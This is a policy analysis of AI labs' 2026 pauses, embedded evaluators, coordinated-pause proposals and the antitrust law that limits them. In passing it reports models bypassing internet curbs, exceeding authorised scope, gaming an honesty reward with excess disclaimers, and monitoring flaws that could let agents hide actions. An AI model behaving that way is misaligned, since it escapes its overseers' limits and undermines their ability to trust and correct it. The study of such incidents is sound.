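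OpenAI stopped again on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that by September 25 the company had announced a pause in training, testing and internal use of its most capable models wherever they could use software tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's statement that it restarted on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

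Two other decisions are less well documented. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of September 28 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Earlier that month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

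The table lists these decisions and Anthropic's November postponement of its next training run. Each waiting time is the time between a decision and its first public report, though rivals may have heard earlier through staff or customers.

| Decision | Who took it | Did a published rule require it? | Days before rivals could know | Stated condition for resuming | Did a rival slow in response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
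| Undo three days of training, February | Anthropic | None cited | At least 184 | Changes to the flawed environments, described afterwards | None known |
| Freeze changes to RL environments, April | Anthropic | None cited | At least 123 | New certification of repaired environments, described afterwards | None known |
| Pause RL on models meant for release, July | OpenAI | Only a general promise | About 29 | None in advance | None known, though news of the incident led Anthropic to check its own tests |
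| Hold back the largest RL run, until August 28 | OpenAI | Only a general promise | Start date not given | More evidence that the model behaves as intended | None known |
| Stop cyber evaluations, July 23 | Anthropic | None cited | 7 | None at first | None known |
| Pause higher-risk RL environments, summer | Anthropic | None cited | Up to 39 | Manual review or a better monitor for those still paused | None known |
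| Slow development of Astra, August 7 | OpenAI | Yes | 0 | The right safeguards in place | None known |
| Pause work on the most capable models, September 20 | OpenAI | Not stated | 5 at most | Confidence in additional safeguards | None known |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Not stated | Unknown | None reported | None known |
| Delay a Muse model | Meta | Not stated | Unknown | None reported | None known |
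| Postpone the next training run, November | Anthropic | Described as a proactive step | Unknown | A delay of at least six weeks | None known |

The companies' accounts do not name the person or committee that made these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, points out that employees decided how to supervise the models and how quickly to resume training. It argues that OpenAI's non-profit must answer for those choices because it kept full control over safety in the restructuring.

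Only the Astra slowdown clearly followed from a specific threshold in a published rule, and it was also the decision rivals could learn about soonest. One case is not enough to conclude that the rule caused OpenAI to be open about it. OpenAI voluntarily told Axios and the White House, and it could have been just as open about the July pause.

OpenAI later presented the July pause as acting on its commitment to "respond appropriately" whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, which may include slowing or stopping. The commitment doesn't define an unacceptable risk, so the company still has to judge each case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the test in similar terms in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company had always said it would act, he wrote, "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

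### Dangers that no threshold had named

Safety frameworks mostly cover what a model could help someone do, but many of the problems in 2026 concerned what models did without being asked. Anthropic's engineers undid its February training by going back to an earlier version of the model after they noticed odd behavior. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. A company would have struggled to write a threshold for such behavior in advance.

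OpenAI had a similar experience with a model it had trained to work on long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that OpenAI paused access to the model after it failed, in limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had missed. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as its cybersecurity incidents revealed. A rule that allowed pauses only after a failed test would not have caught these problems.

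Judgement could also be fast. Anthropic stopped the tests less than a day after reading the test records, without first having to establish that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

Some of these decisions became standing rules. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all RL training and testing that involves tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Rivals can copy the requirement because OpenAI has published it, but no outsider enforces it.

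In April Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual job. This standard was fixed but secret, so it could not have reassured OpenAI at the time.

Drawing on Meta's delay, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, since a company could hold back a model by itself. The other companies' pauses support the claim that a company can hold back alone, but they do not show that it would do so for long if it expected to lose its lead.

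### Pauses that rivals could not match

From late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some of their work, but neither could see how much the other was holding back. On August 14 Anthropic stated that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's pause, describing OpenAI as the first to blink. But Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations three weeks before the statement, and had probably already paused its higher-risk RL environments, which it did not reveal until the end of August. The statement could still be accurate, since those pauses covered only part of Anthropic's work, but a competitor reading it would have underestimated how cautious Anthropic was.

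That mistake matters in the assurance game because hidden caution does not make a rival more trusting. The secrecy also creates a version of the monitoring lag in which the delay hides restraint instead of a breach.

Rivals need to know when a pause ends as well as when it starts. If a competitor had stopped similar work on September 25 to match OpenAI and waited for news that OpenAI was training again, it would have paused for 28 days, while OpenAI paused for 11. A careful company that expects this will be reluctant to join the next pause.

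A competitor also has to know how much work has stopped. OpenAI stressed that its August announcement did not describe a pause on all research, training or products. Anthropic's pauses were also partial, and it could be hard to tell whether they had ended. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic's August post did not specify when the pause on external evaluations would be lifted, although Anthropic had written in the post that the evaluations had resumed.

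The conditions for restarting were mostly too vague for an outsider to check. OpenAI would resume in September when it was confident in its safeguards, which only OpenAI could know. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. On October 22, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported on a separate pilot review that had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

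Anthropic drew much the same distinction in its August post. It described pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety before speed, and argued that pacing across the industry requires coordination and should be "legible and verifiable". By that standard, the summer's pauses counted only as pacing within a company.

### Why the cases cannot settle cause

No company is known to have slowed down because a rival had paused, though one might have done so without admitting it. Most of the pauses followed the same few weeks of alarming incidents, so two companies could have slowed at the same time without either influencing the other.

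The clearest influence came from news of an incident. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review, and it stopped its tests when the review found problems. News of a rival's accident can therefore change what a developer does even when the rival promises nothing. Anthropic might have found the same problems later anyway, but the two-day gap suggests that the disclosure at least sped up the search.

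Companies also choose which decisions to describe. After a public accident, a pause helps a company's reputation, so the company has more reason to report it than to mention times when managers refused staff requests for one. Some restraint also goes unreported. Outsiders might still not know about the February and April decisions if Anthropic had not written its August post. Counting announced pauses therefore cannot show how often private judgement leads to caution.

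The comparison with public rules is also incomplete because nobody can know what would have happened that summer if OpenAI had already published a rule requiring a pause after any escape from a test. OpenAI might have stopped on the same day, and its rivals would have known from the rule what to expect. But OpenAI might instead have written a narrower rule that didn't cover what happened.

### The offer to let evaluators in

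On September 12 Dario Amodei publicly offered to bring *embedded evaluators* into Anthropic. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. No pause had drawn such a direct response. The offer was easier to copy because it involved something another company could do, though neither chief executive had defined exactly what an employee's access included.

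Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators will watch models during training, speak directly to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

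METR's access is a better test of the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15, 33 days after Amodei's offer, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and model design details.

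OpenAI took 65 days. On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it introduced four assessors with much narrower terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run. A broader study of the company's monitoring depends on further agreement.
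- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour after its main training.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a concern about a manager may decide to keep quiet.

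The terms also limit what the assessors can publish. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the pilot. These explanations at least let readers tell a clean result from one that Apollo could not check.

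Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. The article also reports that METR's investigators had only six days on site after the Hugging Face attack, so the new arrangements still give outsiders considerably more time.

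OpenAI has started to admit evaluators but has not yet given them the employee-like access Altman promised. Replying to the public radio report, the company said that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to make its assessments deeper. It also linked them to the White House Accord, which requires outside assessment but not employee-like access. The accord makes it harder to attribute OpenAI's actions to Amodei's offer, since the company might have invited evaluators anyway in order to comply.

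Altman had made the promise in public, so critics could hold him to it. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access after Altman had committed to it. He wrote that nobody had a good answer. Balesni may have a grievance against OpenAI, but anyone can compare the pledge with the published terms.

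An evaluator would help coordination most by checking whether a company is keeping its commitments, including a commitment to pause. Anthropic's description of the evaluator's role includes this task, but thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers it. Anthropic's arrangement has not yet produced public results. On November 23, METR's publication list included two outside reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but no report from the team working inside the company.

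## Joint rules among rivals, and the law that limits them

None of the pauses in 2026 required another company to stop. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) had described a scheme in which one company's failed safety test would stop its competitors too.

### From one failed test to a joint pause

Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and selling it and any similar models. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. The first developer then contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the developers reach a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the threshold for pausing.

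Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and hold back related research, so that nobody could use that research to build the same capability. They could not release their most capable models for public download, because they could not withdraw them later.

In the assurance game, a failed test would be a public signal for every developer to be cautious. Rivals would know in advance what a pause required of them, which they did not in the summer of 2026. But Alaga and Schuett do not propose the hardest terms, a danger threshold and a measure of similarity between models, so a developer could decide that a rival's failed model was nothing like its own.

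False alarms also matter more when one developer's failed test pauses every developer. Suppose each of six developers has an independent 5 percent chance per year of wrongly failing a safe model. The chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause is then about 26 percent a year. Cutting each developer's chance to 1 percent lowers that to about 6 percent. However, a test that rarely fails safe models may also pass dangerous ones more often.

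Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after developers publish test results | Each developer | One company that resists the pressure could cause severe harm |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
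| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | Fines and investigations | A regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

They want the law to require pauses eventually, but consider the mutual auditor especially promising because it is useful and realistic. The auditor would run the same tests on every developer's models and tell the other developers when a model failed. It would do the job of the mediator in the email game.

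Companies could still abuse the scheme by dishonestly triggering a pause, either to hold back competitors when they lead or to catch up when they have fallen behind. Alaga and Schuett hope that transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would deter this, since several teams would probably have to take part in the deception. Auditors must also check that a company releases the same model they tested. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined differed from the one OpenAI released.

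Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the benefits. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a developer should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But a company may accept that duty for its own models and still refuse to stop when a rival's model fails.

### Amodei's proposal for industry coordination

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who could verify any later commitment to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers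 from them, but that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

A limit on speed would apply even when no model had failed a test. This is an advantage over Alaga and Schuett's scheme if tests miss the danger, as they did several times in 2026. But a speed limit more directly restricts what companies produce, which makes the legal problem worse. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

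The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to start setting standards together voluntarily because he expected legislation to take time. By the end of November, he was emphasizing the law more. An Axios article, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), reports that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.

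Suppose a company uses each model to build its successor in 60 days, producing about six generations a year. A rule that added 90 days to each generation would reduce this to between two and three. Rivals could understand such a rule without agreeing on how dangerous any model was, but someone inside the company would have to check when the company first used each model.

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different limit on the same day. They wanted developers to agree on how far AI could surpass human intelligence and to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Both companies supported a common limit, but OpenAI wanted it to restrict models' capability rather than the time between models. Until they choose one, rivals cannot know from either proposal exactly when to stop. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents his own list as a minimum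 for legislation and opposes a broad federal override of state laws.

The researcher Katja Grace has argued that agreement among a few willing leaders may be easier than people assume, and a simple calculation supports her. Suppose caution works only if everyone in the group complies, and each company has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so. For a company in a group of three, the chance that both others comply is 81 percent. In a group of twelve, the chance that all eleven others comply is 31 percent. Only the smaller group meets the two-thirds threshold from the assurance game.

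The drawback of a small agreement is that companies outside it keep developing AI. This matters less if only the most capable firm creates danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, than if any company's AI could cause a disaster. A small agreement could therefore gain some time, but how much depends on how far behind the outsiders are.

### The accord and the planned standards body

Six companies signed the White House Accord of September 29. Besides the internal controls, internal checks, outside auditors and board committees described earlier, they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the leaders of Microsoft, AMD and other technology companies attended the ceremony but did not sign. The accord carries no legal penalties, though President Trump called it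 "morally binding".

The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that models don't break into other systems. The signatories chose no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company's auditor might accept controls that another's would reject. The accord also sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model, audits without such a limit leave the labs racing.

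The regular meetings could matter more than the four commitments. The companies could use the meetings to agree on a shared test or a waiting period, and each would see the others accept it. But the accord does not require them to reach such an agreement or set a deadline for one.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun discussing a more permanent arrangement before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which also gives the body's proposed name.

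The Information reported that the three companies later decided to go ahead without the government. The body would therefore start without the legal backing that keeps firms from leaving FINRA, the organization it is modeled on.

There is no reliable sign that the authority had started work by early December 2026. The Axios article of December 2 listed the accord among the events since Amodei's first essay, but reported no new laws and "no real enforcement". A developer deciding that month whether to slow down could not yet rely on the authority to judge its rivals.

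### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law protects customers from competitors that stop competing. If three bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes scarcer and more expensive, and a court will not consider their reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause by AI companies could look like such an agreement.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever their justification. A pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might put it in this category.

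A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and, if the company loses, paying three times the damage. If 10 million subscribers each lost $20, the companies would owe $600 million.

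The antitrust risk depends on which version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme the companies choose. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because each company decides alone. A joint contract carries the most risk. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, but Felstead warns that one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Alaga and Schuett had hoped that separate contracts would avoid the problem, though they noted that they are not antitrust experts. They also advised companies not to retaliate against those that refused to join, which rules out one way communities usually enforce a common rule.

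Rivals are more likely to trust a pause if it includes firm commitments, notice of failures, verification and consequences for cheating. These features put coordination in direct conflict with the law because, as Felstead points out, they also help prove that the companies made an agreement. If Congress required a pause, the conflict would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

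European law creates a similar difficulty. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Alaga and Schuett warn that even communicating about plans to pause might break this rule.

### Sharing a danger without sharing a plan

Companies can exchange safety information with much less risk. A developer that learns from a rival about a new way to defeat safeguards still decides for itself what to build and sell. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical and doesn't reveal prices or production plans.

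Alaga and Schuett suggest that a developer could report a dangerous capability without saying whether it would pause or urging others to pause. An auditor could also pass on the warning, so that competitors would not have to speak to each other. Rivals could use the warning to fix a shared flaw, but they would not learn whether the first developer was being cautious, which is the information they need most in the assurance game.

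*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 to exempt AI companies that share information about threats. As Mills describes it, the exemption is narrow, so companies that agreed to slow down could not safely rely on it.

Uncertainty about antitrust rules predates these proposals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside AI companies that working with competitors would attract antitrust investigations, and notes that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they later opened a public inquiry into new ones. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. In November 2026, contributors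 to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law was enough or agencies needed to clarify it.

### Safety rules that also protect the leaders

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration described the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, similarly called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

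Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules more easily than small ones. If risk assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 40 percent for one earning $50 million. A rule could reduce this disadvantage by applying only to the most capable models, as Alaga and Schuett propose. But Axios notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, so a generous exemption for small developers would leave some risks unregulated.

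A shared limit on the pace of AI development could protect the leading companies even if complying cost nothing, because companies that slow down together keep their relative positions. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In his view, keeping that advantage makes the plan acceptable to companies that would not slow down alone, but a competitor trying to catch up might object to the plan mainly for that reason.

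Critics also distrust the people making the offer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks.

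The danger could be real despite these motives. A rule can both prevent a disaster and protect the companies that wrote it. The terms matter more than the sincerity of the people proposing them. A general permission to slow down would be easier to use against competitors than an exemption that covered only specified safety measures, expired after a fixed period and left the decisions to an independent body. Felstead also wants any exemption to be narrow, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

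### Does publicity make an agreement safer in law?

Six days after Amodei published his September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

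The case relies on public statements by the companies' leaders. Amodei called for coordination, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, supported him the same day. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* summarises the accusation as "publicly agreeing" to slow down. Speaking openly did not protect the companies from being sued.

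The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement. The September statements set no speed, date or trigger, so they are weak evidence of an agreement and gave rivals little to coordinate on. A detailed public pledge would be more useful to a cautious developer, but it would also give the plaintiffs stronger evidence.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The law therefore leaves developers free to use private judgement or to publish a rule that binds only themselves. They face legal risk when they agree with each other to follow the same rule. American courts do not infer an agreement merely because competitors behave alike, so companies could separately adopt a standard published by a government or an independent laboratory. The standard would work as a focal point without companies having to promise each other anything.

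A conditional promise can carry more legal risk. Felstead quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In an assurance game, this is the reassurance a rival wants, but a lawyer might see it as an offer to make a deal. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon booklets. The agency alleged that the company had used a public call with investors to invite its main competitor to end a price war. That case concerned prices, and a court might view a safety pledge differently, but it shows that speaking in public is not in itself a defence.

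Asking the government to act is safer because American law generally protects competitors that lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The lawsuit also cites the July 2026 statement by AI employees, but that statement asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Amodei likewise suggested that the government mediate talks between companies or "at least enable" them. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but the letter would not stop a state or a customer from suing.

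Publishing an agreement can help companies defend it when a court applies the rule of reason, because judges can see whether the terms cover only safety tests or also prices and release dates. Private talks invite more suspicion, and competitors that secretly limit output can face criminal charges. But publication makes an agreement easier to detect, and it does not make an illegal agreement legal.

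### How the FTC can enforce a public promise

A company that publishes a rule alone avoids most of the antitrust risk but risks a case under the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A developer that told customers it never released a model without an outside test, and then released one untested, could face a case even though no AI law required the test.

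The FTC has used this power over security promises before. In 2020 it alleged that Zoom had falsely told users that its video meetings had end-to-end encryption, which would have kept even Zoom from seeing them. Zoom settled and agreed to set up a security programme, but paid no fine. Larger penalties usually come when a company breaks the order that ended its first case. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

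This gives outsiders a way to punish a broken promise, which, judging by the assurance game, can make the promise more believable. But the law protects customers rather than competitors. A hospital buying an AI system probably cares whether the developer tested it, but it is harder to show that a promise to pause training a future model affected anyone's decision to subscribe to the current one. The promises that rivals most need to trust may therefore be among the hardest for the FTC to enforce.

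The FTC can rarely bring this kind of case over an unpublished policy, because customers cannot be misled by a promise they have never seen. It can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial harm, whatever a company has said, but it must then prove the harm rather than a broken promise. Alaga and Schuett think regulators might use their existing powers in this way if a company ignored a publicly known test failure.

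Companies can reduce their risk by making vague promises. Suppose a developer would lose 50 if it breached a precise promise, and it thinks there is a 10 percent chance it will one day want to break that promise. Its expected loss from publishing the promise is then 5. If vaguer wording reduces the chance of a provable breach to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.5. The developer's lawyers will prefer "we will respond appropriately" to "we will stop training within 24 hours", though a rival would know what to expect only from the second.

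The threat of enforcement can make existing promises more credible while discouraging new ones. California requires large developers to publish a framework, which makes it harder for them to stay silent, but they still choose the wording. A developer can also weaken its framework just before a release, and customers would then struggle to prove that it had broken a promise still in force.

A company could close part of this gap by promising 90 days' public notice before it weakened any safety rule. It could still change its rules, and its lawyers would know exactly when the old promise stopped applying. If it weakened a rule without notice, the FTC could treat the missing notice as the broken promise, without having to decide whether the new rule was safe enough.
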